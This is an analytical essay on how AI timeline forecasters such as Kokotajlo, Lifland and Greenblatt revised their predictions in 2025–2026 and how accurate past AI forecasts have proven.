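The survey's 91 respondents were volunteers from two forums, so they can't represent forecasters in general, or even the forums' own users. Respondents were also not asked how much weight they gave to each person they named. Commenters suspected that the survey understated deference. Some of the less famous people named may themselves defer to Cotra or Yudkowsky. Respondents may also have claimed independent views because such views are admired. Anonymity may not prevent this, since people are uncomfortable admitting even to themselves that their opinions came from someone else.

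Surprisingly few respondents relied on Metaculus or the surveys of AI researchers. The group preferred a handful of people who had written out their reasoning at length. That choice is defensible, because a median forecast comes with no reasoning for readers to check. But it also makes the whole group vulnerable to one person's mistake. For two years, the person they relied on most used a figure for algorithmic progress that was much too low.

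### Trust that looks like argument

Before the survey, Clarke suspected in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (2022) that everything the community knew about timelines came from about ten people, and that everyone else was treating the resulting forecasts as independent impressions. The post recommends stating the source along with the predicted date, for example by saying that the date came from putting one's own numbers into Cotra's model after half an hour's thought.

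That remedy assumes that people know when they are deferring. A user called Emrik doubted this in a comment. Emrik suggested that someone who hears that AI is a certain number of years away "because XYZ technical reasons" may believe the reasons persuaded them, when they were using the reasons as an excuse to trust the speaker. Clarke admitted to having done this often. A listener who can't assess a technical argument has little to go on besides the speaker's confidence and reputation, but will still remember the argument as the reason for their belief.

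Selection also affects which arguments people hear. Emrik gave the example of philosophers of religion, 70% of whom accept or lean towards theism, compared with 16% of philosophers overall, because people who believe in God are more likely to take up the subject. Similarly, someone learning about AI timelines will mostly meet people who found the case for short ones compelling enough to work on it. Lifland's 2021 discount was a correction for this, so it was a reasoned response to other people's opinions even though it involved no evidence about AI.

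Evan Gaensbauer, another commenter, remembered more than a dozen people telling him in 2018 that AI was about to reach a certain milestone. When asked why, they said that smart people they trusted believed it. Those people had heard it from others, and the claim eventually traced back to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. The prediction came true about a year later. Hassabis had good information and deferring to him worked, but all of those confident forecasts relied on what one person knew.

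Cotra gives the most candid list of reasons of the three, but we can't tell from it how much Shulman's arguments persuaded her and how much it mattered that they came from him. She may not know either. A forecaster's later behaviour is better evidence. Someone who moved because of an argument should move back if it turns out to be wrong, whereas someone who moved out of trust will tend to keep the new forecast for as long as the trusted person does. At the end of 2024, Lifland cited a new model as a reason for moving to 2032. When corrections to that model in 2025 pointed to later dates, Lifland's median moved later too.

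## Why did forecasts lengthen in 2025 and shorten in 2026?

Like Lifland, several other forecasters moved their dates later during 2025. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) charts the AGI medians that thirteen people published between 2023 and April 2026, along with those of Metaculus and FutureSearch itself, which sells AI research and forecasting tools. Most of the dates moved earlier between 2023 and early 2025. Over the rest of 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Metaculus, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford all moved later, and only Todd moved earlier. Everyone who revised between January and April 2026 moved earlier.

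The chart defines AGI as AI that can do most purely cognitive labor better, faster and more cheaply than people, a definition its author admits is a stretch for some of the forecasters. The chart also rounds every forecast to one of four dates (about 2023, early 2025, late 2025 and April 2026), so a revision from January 2026, about when opinion was turning, can appear under late 2025. The list of forecasters is hand-picked and leaves out anyone who named a date once and stuck to it. At least four of the thirteen worked on *AI 2027* or the forecasts behind it. That scenario, which the AI Futures Project's founders published in April 2025, describes AI automating its own development during 2027.

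A pattern this one-sided still needs a common cause. If ten people revised for unrelated reasons, all ten would move the same way about one time in 500. The forecasters could have been reacting to the same evidence or sharing the same mood.

### Why dates moved later in 2025

Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecasts have the fullest record. The table combines their past medians, which the AI Futures Project published in January 2026, with the project's April update. The April dates are approximate because the project reported only that both medians moved earlier by about a year and a half.

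| When | Forecaster | AGI median | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Kokotajlo | 2027 → 2028 | An argument that Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic were developing |
| April 2025 | Lifland | 2032 → 2031 | The model behind *AI 2027* gave early dates |
| July 2025 | Lifland | 2031 → 2033 | Corrections to that model, and "downlift" |
| August 2025 | Kokotajlo | 2028 → end of 2029 | Broad agreement with an analysis by Greenblatt |
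| November 2025 | Kokotajlo | End of 2029 → 2030 | Events were moving more slowly than in *AI 2027* |
| November 2025 | Lifland | 2033 → 2035 | Early results from a new model |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | End of 2030 → about mid-2029 | Faster progress in coding than expected |
| April 2026 | Lifland | Start of 2035 → about mid-2033 | Faster progress in coding than expected |

Part of the lengthening comes from the passage of time, because if the yearly chance of AGI is constant, the median date moves a year later with each year that passes without AGI. Between the turn of 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median moved about three and a half years later and Lifland's about two and a half. Subtracting one year leaves roughly two and a half years to explain for Kokotajlo and one and a half for Lifland.

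Much of Lifland's shift came from repairs to a forecasting model. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview on an AI safety research podcast, he credits Peter Johnson and titotal, the blogger who also found the flaw in the LEAP question, with pointing out problems in the model. The model's date for a superhuman coder was December 2028, but his own median was 2030, partly in case the model was wrong. That July he moved his median another two years later, so he had probably allowed for too little error.

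The direction of the corrections is not very surprising, because critics who doubted the early date in *AI 2027* had much more reason to look for mistakes that made it too early than for mistakes that made it too late. Criticism of a famous early forecast will therefore tend to lengthen timelines, whatever is happening in AI.

The model was also sensitive to a number that nobody can measure yet. Lifland expects each doubling of the time horizon to come more easily than the last, because AI should eventually outperform people on tasks of any length, which amounts to an infinite horizon. If the next doubling takes D months and each later one takes r times as long as the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after

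D / (1 − r) months.

With D at 5.5 months, that is 55 months if r is 0.90 and 110 months if r is 0.95. (The real model measures progress in computation and better algorithms, not months.) Lifland chose his value of r by estimating how much harder one jump in task length is than another, without looking at what his estimates implied for the model. This guards against choosing a value to suit a date, but the value still rests on intuition.

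The "downlift" in the table presumably refers to an experiment METR published that July, in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools than without them. This was a real and surprising measurement.

Kokotajlo's reasons involve other people more. In February 2025 he said that Lifland and Jurkovic's argument had convinced him, but probably because events such as the "pretraining slowdown" had already shaped his intuitions. In that slowdown, companies seemed to be gaining less from training ever larger models on text. In August he gave his new median the day after a conversation with Greenblatt.

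Greenblatt, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had just revised his own forecast after the release of GPT-5. He cut his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%. He had thought there was a significant chance of a large leap in 2025. Since seeing one would have made him shorten his forecast, he had to lengthen it when none came.

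A reader asked whether Greenblatt was giving too much weight to one model, which OpenAI might have designed to be cheap to run. The objection only partly applies, because most of his argument rested on the year's trend. His guess that doublings would take about 170 days over the next two years was weaker.

In an 80,000 Hours article on the swings, Rob Wiblin attributes the general lengthening mainly to disappointment with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Companies had trained them on mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answer, and many people hoped the skill would carry over to messier work such as booking a flight, but it mostly did not. More than two-thirds of the gain also seemed to come from giving models longer to think, and there were not enough chips to keep increasing thinking time. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that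 this kind of training might be only a millionth as efficient as training on human text.

One senior employee at an AI company told Wiblin that all this had lengthened his timeline, because skills carrying over to other work had been one plausible way to get very rapid progress and no longer looked viable. That is a sound reason to revise a forecast, but the technical case was weaker than it seemed at the time. Epoch AI replied to Ord that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls five- to tenfold a year, and the data behind the one-millionth estimate were thin. Wiblin was not confident in the explanation, since companies have always found something new to scale up when the last thing stopped producing gains.

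### What moved the April 2026 forecasts

In April 2026, the AI Futures Project moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

Of the inputs to Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecasts, their estimate of METR's doubling time is the closest to a measurement. Both had put it at 5.5 months, but Kokotajlo cut it to 4 and Lifland to 4.5. METR's revised set of tasks showed a faster trend than the old one, new models including Claude Opus 4.6 continued that trend, and the forecasters reanalysed the older data. The change therefore came partly from new evidence about AI, partly from better measurement and partly from further thought. The data did not determine the estimate, since the two forecasters chose different values.

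Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one. He cited "the impressiveness of Opus 4.6", which is a judgment about a model, not a measurement of the required horizon.

To roughly estimate how much each change matters, suppose the 80% horizon in early 2026 was one hour, a working year is 2,000 hours, and the doubling time stays constant.

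| Doubling time | Horizon required | Doublings needed | Months to arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 3 years | 12.6 | 69 |
| 4 months | 3 years | 12.6 | 50 |
| 5.5 months | 1 year | 11.0 | 60 |
| 4 months | 1 year | 11.0 | 44 |

The faster doubling alone removes 19 months, the lower requirement alone removes nine, and together they remove 25. Kokotajlo's actual dates are earlier because he expects doublings to speed up. Lifland's median moved about as far as Kokotajlo's, although the update reports no change in the horizon he requires. The faster trend was therefore enough to shift a forecast by more than a year.

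Kokotajlo may have counted Opus 4.6 twice. Its measured time horizon helped make the trend look faster, and its impressiveness then led him to lower the time horizon he required. This would be legitimate if Opus 4.6 was more useful at work than its time horizon suggested, because the requirement depends on how useful a model with a given horizon is in practice. Some evidence, mostly from Greenblatt, suggested that it was.

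### Greenblatt's round trip

In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (Redwood Research, 2026; SWE means software engineering), Greenblatt raised his probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to about 26%. At the start of 2025, he had put it at 25%. The events of 2025 up to August had roughly halved his odds, and those of the next seven months roughly doubled them.

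His reasons are unusually specific. Two successive rounds of new models had beaten his expectations. He had also given AI agents two software projects that he thought would take people 3 to 30 years. The agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on each, though the code was poor. He estimated that the 50% time horizon on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas was about 20 times longer than on METR's tasks, when he had expected it to be about four times longer. On such tasks, agents can write their own tests and keep correcting mistakes until the code passes.

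He also listed evidence on the other side. Most AI research is hard or expensive to check, the models' judgment was poor and improving more slowly than their other abilities, and on a real AI research task they made only a few days' to a week's worth of progress. A forecaster merely caught up in the excitement would be unlikely to include this.

He calls his numbers "pretty reflectively unstable", and in the week before publishing he had moved towards later dates just from thinking more. In the LessWrong discussion of the AI Futures Project's April update, he first placed himself between Kokotajlo and Lifland, then looked more closely at his own views and found he was close to Lifland.

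These changes would count as movement without learning under Augenblick and Rabin's measure. The squared changes add up to 0.022, while his uncertainty about the 2028 deadline ended slightly higher than it began. However, one person's record on one question can't show overreaction. His return to 25% also implied that he expected faster progress than before, because by March 2026 AI had over a year less to meet the deadline.

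### Why little moved in August

The AI Futures Project's August update moved its forecast dates only slightly earlier, even though stronger models had come out since April. The forecasters already expected a stronger model every few months, so releases roughly on trend gave them little reason to revise. Most of the update described new ways to estimate the same date.

Their preferred method uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. It assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. If u is today's uplift, U is the uplift at which the Automated Coder arrives and d is the doubling time, the wait is

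d × log₂[(U − 1) / (u − 1)].

Kokotajlo's median values of u = 2, U = 20 and d = 5 months give about 21 months, or a date in spring 2028.

The doubling time came from surveys of Anthropic's staff, whose estimates of their own speed-up rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. That implies a doubling every two months. Kokotajlo lengthened this to about 3.5 months because the model behind the later figure was well ahead of the usual trend, then to 5 months because he was "partly deferring" to Lifland and Greenblatt, who felt that growth was slower. With 3.5 months the wait would have been about 15 months, so deferring to them added roughly half a year.

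Forecasters rarely disclose an adjustment like this so openly. It was probably sensible, since Anthropic's employees may exaggerate how much their own product helps them. A constant exaggeration would not matter much, because if staff always reported twice the real gain, the reported gain would still double at the same rate. But the earlier survey figure is a median among some of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, while the later one is a geometric mean. Part of the growth may therefore come from who answered and how Anthropic summarized the answers.

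The other methods extrapolate METR's time horizons and AI companies' revenue, and all three gave similar dates. Kokotajlo was struck that they agreed "independently" and became slightly more confident. Their agreement is weaker evidence than that implies, because the same people chose the parameters for each method. They assumed revenue would grow 5 to 7 times a year, although Anthropic's had been growing tenfold. The update acknowledges that the forecasters may have unconsciously favoured numbers that confirmed their views, and that Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before setting his own values.

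The August update also clarified the wording of the April question. From then on, the forecasts assumed that AI development would go as fast as is technically feasible, without governments slowing it down. Some of the forecasters had assumed this all along, so the new wording probably changed the dates little.

### Did the evidence reverse, or only the mood?

Wiblin thinks sentiment swung noisily while progress stayed steady. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score, showed the best models improving about twice as fast after April 2024 as before, with GPT-5 in the middle of the faster trend. The index showed no unusual change in the summer of 2025 or the following winter. Wiblin thought people were probably too calm in autumn 2025 and probably too alarmed in February 2026.

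But steady progress can be a reason to revise a forecast. Todd recalls that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last, so many of his forecasts were halfway between it and the older, slower one. For a forecaster in that position, each further month on the faster trend was evidence for an earlier date. Greenblatt, by contrast, had put substantial weight on a leap above the trend, so the same steady progress moved his forecast later. Forecasters with different expectations should react differently to the same year, so it is a little suspicious that nearly all of those on the chart moved later.

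Some evidence did change direction, mostly about how useful the models were. METR's later work with programmers found that AI made them 4% to 20% faster, whereas its 2025 experiment had found a slowdown. METR thought the new estimate was still too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. By February 2026, nine months after its release, Claude Code's annualized revenue exceeded $2.5 billion. Estimates of how fast time horizons were growing also changed. In August 2025, Greenblatt calculated that they were doubling every 135 days that year (about four and a half months), but by the following spring he put the 2025 figure at about three and a half months.

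Wiblin suggests that steadily improving models may have become worth using in ordinary workplaces, which would explain a sudden burst of adoption without any jump in ability. That change would still be a good reason to shorten a forecast for the Automated Coder, because that milestone is defined by what a company finds useful. Someone who expected the models to become useful in 2028 and saw it happen in 2026 has learned something about the date, even if test scores rose smoothly.

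Later events support the 2026 revisions more than the 2025 ones. Forecast dates held steady in August and moved earlier again in November, after METR's report on Anthropic. If excitement had pushed them too early in February, they should have drifted later as it faded. The 2025 lengthening mostly reversed within months. It was partly a response to real disappointments, but forecasters probably read too much into a pause in visible gains in usefulness.

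Evidence and shared arguments moved both Kokotajlo and Lifland, but herding between them explains little of either swing. They work together, read the same data and discuss it constantly, yet their AGI medians were about five years apart at the start of 2025 and about four years apart in January 2026. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, Lifland guessed that, apart from the model's parameters, the biggest source of their disagreement over the Automated Coder was "a pure vibes-level difference" in where progress in coding agents seemed to lead.

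### Company leaders and hype

Company leaders were far more confident than most forecasters at the start of 2025. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Amodei telling the World Economic Forum that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything. Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025, which did not happen.

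In March 2025 Anthropic also made an official forecast, telling the US government that "powerful AI" could emerge as soon as late 2026 or early 2027. By this it meant systems at least as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most fields, which could do long tasks by themselves and run in millions of copies. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, which Greenblatt wrote in late 2025, found that an Anthropic blog post made the forecast sound more certain than the submission did. The blog post said that Anthropic expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027, while the essay by Amodei that it cited said only that they could come as early as 2026 and might take much longer.

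Greenblatt put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%. The trend in METR's measurements pointed to AI completing 16-hour tasks by the end of 2026, whereas Anthropic's forecast seemed to require AI that could do all of a research engineer's work by then. Amodei had also predicted in March 2025 that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months, and as far as Greenblatt could tell, that had not happened on time. He thought the share of code written by AI was a poor measure anyway, because Anthropic's staff reported working only 20–40% faster while AI wrote much of their code.

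Independent forecasters did not simply follow company leaders. By September 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Greenblatt had all moved their forecasts later, while Anthropic still stood by its own. If company statements had driven independent forecasts, the gap between the two should not have widened that year.

In his post, Greenblatt also said in advance what would change his mind. If by June 2026 AI was making research engineers about three times as productive and usually completing tasks of several weeks, he would bring his median for fully automated AI research forward to around mid-2029. If engineers were only 1.75 times as productive by the end of the year, he would move it slightly later. For progress in between, he expected to shorten his timeline somewhat. In the schedule he had worked out for Anthropic's prediction, AI would usually finish huge, easily checked software projects by October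 or November 2026. By early 2026, Claude had written a C compiler almost unaided. His spring revision therefore followed the kind of surprise he had described beforehand.

The AI Futures Project treats company insiders' early dates as weak evidence, but it noted in April that researchers it respected were "doubling down" on them, in private as well as in public. Private statements are less likely to be marketing, though they can be just as biased. Company leaders do sometimes move their dates later, as Amodei did during 2025, according to the FutureSearch chart.

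OpenAI's statements are even harder to use as evidence. In late 2025 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave March 2028 as the company's internal goal for automated AI research and warned that the company's dates might be quite wrong. A company sets goals partly to motivate its staff, so we can infer less about the likely date from a goal than from a forecast.

### What the newspapers reported

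The press made the 2025 lengthening look larger than it was. In January 2026 several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had postponed his forecast. According to the AI Futures Project, some wrongly implied that he had been confident of 2027, and some mistakenly compared the year he had once thought most likely with a new median.

The most likely year (the mode) in an AI forecast is usually earlier than the median, because the probability distribution has a long tail of late dates. When *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was already 2028. By early 2026 his median was 2030, and his most likely year was still around 2028 or 2029. Comparing the 2027 in the title with his later median of 2030 therefore makes a two-year revision look like three. He still gave AGI about a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027.

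Newspapers also credited Kokotajlo with numbers that were Lifland's. The project's website showed results for Lifland's settings by default and labeled them as his beside the graph, but Kokotajlo is better known. The project has since made Kokotajlo's settings the default.

The title of AI 2027 caused some of this trouble. Lifland says the story's dates matched lead author Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, but his median had moved later by publication. They kept the dates because moving the events to 2028 or 2029 would have required a lot of rewriting. The scenario reached far more people than any later correction, and readers who took 2027 from its title were adopting a date that was no longer Kokotajlo's median.

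Outdated forecasts could also be later than the forecaster's current view. In the AXRP interview, recorded in early 2026, Lifland gave a median of 2032 for the Automated Coder and warned that he might soon move it earlier. The episode came out in August, four months after he had moved his median to mid-2030.

### Forecasts at the end of 2026

By December, the range of published forecasts had moved much closer to the present. Dwarkesh Patel had spent a year and a half arguing that AI's inability to learn on the job was holding it back, but in November he defended a forecast of superintelligence by 2030 in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). That month he also interviewed Paul Christiano, who gave a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

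Demis Hassabis's predicted wait for AGI has shortened mostly because time has passed. In January 2025 he thought AGI was probably three to five years away, which meant early 2028 to early 2030. By the second half of 2026, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon'*, he expected it within two to three years, which meant between the second half of 2028 and the second half of 2029. He said he was "updating nearer and nearer", but while his range had narrowed, its late end was only a few months earlier. He sets a demanding standard for AGI, the full range of human cognitive abilities, and has proposed testing for it by training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could work out general relativity.

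More than a decade ago, Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind with Hassabis, first gave roughly even odds of human-level AI by 2028, so the swings of 2025 and 2026 could not have caused that forecast.

Forecasters still have not converged. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) brought together Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, whose forecast is among the latest on the FutureSearch chart. Kokotajlo gave more than a 50% chance that a rapid acceleration would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Erdil gave about 20%. Erdil's median for full automation was 2040. For 2027, Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any game on the Steam store and control robots well enough to fold laundry at about human speed. These predictions differ so much that at least one of them should have to revise his forecast substantially by the end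 of that year.

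## Have the revisions made forecasts more accurate?

Many forecasts of AI test scores, company revenues and progress on particular tasks can now be checked against what happened. If forecasters revise in response to evidence, their forecasts should become more accurate, whereas if they follow the prevailing mood, their forecasts should overshoot and then reverse.

### What a revision should achieve

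Call the first forecast f₁, the revised forecast f₂ and the outcome z. Then

(z − f₁)² = (z − f₂)² + (f₂ − f₁)² + 2(z − f₂)(f₂ − f₁)

For a rational forecaster, the last term averages zero, because the error that remains after a revision should be uncorrelated with the revision. A rational revision therefore reduces the squared error, on average, by the square of the revision's size.

If a forecaster raises a prediction of AI's score on a test from 40 points to 60, the squared error should fall by 20², or 400, on average. If AI scores 70, the squared error falls by 800, from 900 to 100, and the forecaster revised too little. If AI scores 50, the squared error is 100 before and after the revision, so the forecaster revised too much and gained no accuracy.

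One such result proves little. A single surprise can make many forecasts wrong in the same direction, because most AI forecasts depend on how fast the whole field moves. Errors in the same direction year after year are more telling, because forecasters should have learned from the first miss.

### The 2022 tournament

The 2022 tournament of superforecasters and experts had 172 questions, of which 38 have resolved. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the forecasts on those 38, four of which were about AI's performance on hard tests. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

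| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, in July 2025. If the four results were independent, the chance of all four happening would be 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' estimates and 1 in 500 by the experts'. But they were not independent, because better language models were behind all four, so together they are closer to one large surprise than to four.

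The same people expected too much of climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. So the forecasters weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Experts were more optimistic than superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate, and the two groups were about equally accurate over all the questions. The experts' better record on AI may therefore come as much from enthusiasm for their subject as from insight.

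Individual participants were no more accurate than two crude rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. Many questions were about unlikely events or quantities that change slowly, which suits such rules. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat the trend rule either.

### The same tasks, forecast twice

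AI Impacts asked researchers about the same 32 tasks in 2016 and 2022, so we can check whether the later forecasts were better. Alexander graded both surveys in *Through a Glass Darkly* in June 2023. AI had done nine of the tasks by then, according to the stricter of his two lists.

| Task | Median in 2016 | Median in 2022 | Year AI did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win at the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
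| Sort unfamiliar objects into classes | 2020 or 2021 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Write simple Python code | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Learn to sort very long lists of numbers | 2021 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Answer easily searched factual questions | 2021 | 2026 or 2027 | 2022 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Answer questions that have no settled answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Explain its moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
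| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |

On these tasks, researchers' average error rose from about two years in 2016 to nearly six in 2022, even though they had six more years of evidence.

Alexander suggests that many respondents pick a number of years that sounds reasonable, such as five for a fairly hard task, and give the same number whenever someone asks. Across all the tasks, the typical forecast date moved three years later between the two surveys. Researchers who always answer "five years" will look accurate if AI does the task five years after the first survey, but far off if they repeat the answer when it is months away. ChatGPT did five of the nine tasks about three months after the 2022 survey closed, and researchers had forecast that those five were four to ten years away.

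Alexander also counts nine early arrivals and no late ones for the 2022 survey, but that comparison is biased because the earliest date the 2022 group gave for any task was 2024, so no task could have been late by June 2023. The table is also biased, because it contains only tasks that AI had done by then. Researchers also moved their dates later for folding laundry, from 2021 or 2022 to 2027, and for beating people at the video game *Angry Birds*, from 2020 to 2024. AI had done neither by mid-2023, so the revision improved the forecasts for those tasks.

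Some revisions were large and in the right direction. In 2016 the median researcher expected AI to prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals in 2066, and in 2022 the median was 2037. AI had done so by 2026 at the latest, so the revision cut the error from about 40 years to about 11 but was still far too small.

### Metaculus on AI questions

Alexander reports how Metaculus forecasts on 1,373 resolved yes-or-no questions, 56 of them about AI, compared with Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates an event's probability from how often it has happened before. Metaculus beat the rule by 1.25 points on questions in general and by 0.88 points on the AI questions. Its AI forecasts were therefore useful but less so, though the AI questions may have been harder.

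Forecasters have not always underestimated AI. In an earlier batch of questions, users if anything expected too much of it. On 41 yes-or-no questions about whether some AI development would happen by a given date, their probabilities implied that about 17 would happen, but 11 did. If the questions were independent and the probabilities accurate, a shortfall that large would have a chance of about 2.5%. On 16 questions that asked for a number, AI progress was faster than forecast eight times and slower eight times. But the users were overconfident, since only two of the 16 answers fell within the range they had given a 50% chance, when about eight should have.

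The clearest reversal is in the forecast date for weak AGI, which fell sharply around the release of GPT-3 and then rose by fifteen years. Alexander interprets the fall as an overreaction to GPT-3. But if the current forecast of 2028 is roughly right, the rise was a bigger mistake than the fall.

### Forecasts for 2025

Around the start of 2025, 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals, forecast the coming year in a survey run by the AI Digest. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the outcomes.

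| Question | When asked | Forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
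| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Two of the five test forecasts were almost exact, one was too high and two were too low. On Cybench, some respondents had not extended the existing trend, and others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores that suggested skill at cyberattacks.

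The revenue forecast was too low by nearly half, even though the respondents were more optimistic about AI than nearly anyone else. This was partly because the survey gave them an outdated figure for the companies' revenue, but they also underestimated growth. Even the faster growth that respondents commonly assumed, a tripling, would have raised revenue from the correct starting figure of about $6.4 billion to only $19 billion. Revenue actually grew almost fivefold.

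They did poorly on OpenAI's ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave a 60% chance that the company would raise its rating for cybersecurity risk, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three. The average squared error is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have earned by answering 50% each time, though three questions are too few to tell skill from luck. (OpenAI dropped a fourth category before the year ended.)

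### What the panel expected of 2026

AI has already done several of the things the LEAP panel made forecasts about. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of the problems on a hard coding test, LiveCodeBench Pro, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI*, GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. But the test is coarse. A commenter pointed out that the problem set had only 15 problems, that GPT-5.2 solved five of them, and that earlier models had already solved three between them.

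In April 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long METR's 80% time horizon, then 1.5 hours, would be at the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours 6 minutes.

Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in the 8.4 months left in the year takes log₂(3.4/1.5), or 1.2 doublings, which is one every seven months. METR had published that average rate in early 2025 for the years since 2019, but horizons had grown considerably faster since then. The experts expected growth to slow sharply after 2026. Their median date for an eight-hour horizon was 2030, which together with the 3.4-hour forecast implies one doubling every two and a half to three years. Superforecasters said 2028 and the public 2037.

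METR updated its measurements on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a post whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models could by then finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months.

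The panel was asked about 80% reliability, but the working-week horizon probably does not refer to that level. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), on LessWrong, gives GPT-5's horizon as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% reliability and 25 minutes at 80%, a ratio of about 5.5. If that ratio holds, a 40-hour horizon at 50% corresponds to about seven hours at 80%, which would be double the panel's forecast for 2026 and close to what experts expected for 2030.

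These figures are rough. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), by a LessWrong user, reanalyses METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. A plausible systematic error in those times could make every horizon wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The panel mostly misjudged the rate of growth, so its forecast would still have been wrong after correcting for such an error.

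The largest misses were in mathematics. Murphy and colleagues report that in 2025 the median expert expected AI to score 75% on the three easier tiers of the FrontierMath benchmark by 2030, and 23% of experts expected at least 90%. The technology outlet QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier in September 2026, so AI has almost certainly passed the median forecast for 2030 four years early.

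LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts in August and September 2025, and the panel gave a 60% chance that AI would help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. According to Bazir, the median expert gave 20% by 2030. In November 2026, a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, one of these problems. If the yearly chance were constant, a 20% chance by the end of 2030 would imply only about a 5% chance by November 2026.

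On the 2040 question alone, 60% was a respectable forecast. The quarter of experts who gave more than 81% did very well, while another quarter gave less than 30%. The serious error was about speed, and it went in the same direction as the errors on coding, on time horizons and in the 2022 tournament. The institute had published most of the tournament's AI results by September 2025, and people who had fully learned from them should not have kept missing in the same direction, so this looks like underreaction. Some of the error may instead reflect a true acceleration that nobody could have foreseen from past trends.

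### Scoring individual revisions

METR's November figures also let us score a few revisions that individuals made.

| Forecaster | Quantity | Earlier forecast | Revised in spring 2026 | METR, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Doubling time | 5.5 months | 4 months | about 3.6 months |
| Lifland | Doubling time | 5.5 months | 4.5 months | about 3.6 months |
| Cotra | 50% horizon at the end of 2026 | 24 hours | over 100 hours | about 40 hours |

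Kokotajlo and Lifland both revised their estimates towards the later measurement but not far enough, as forecasters do when they underreact to evidence. Some of the data behind METR's figure already existed in the spring, so their revisions were not pure predictions.

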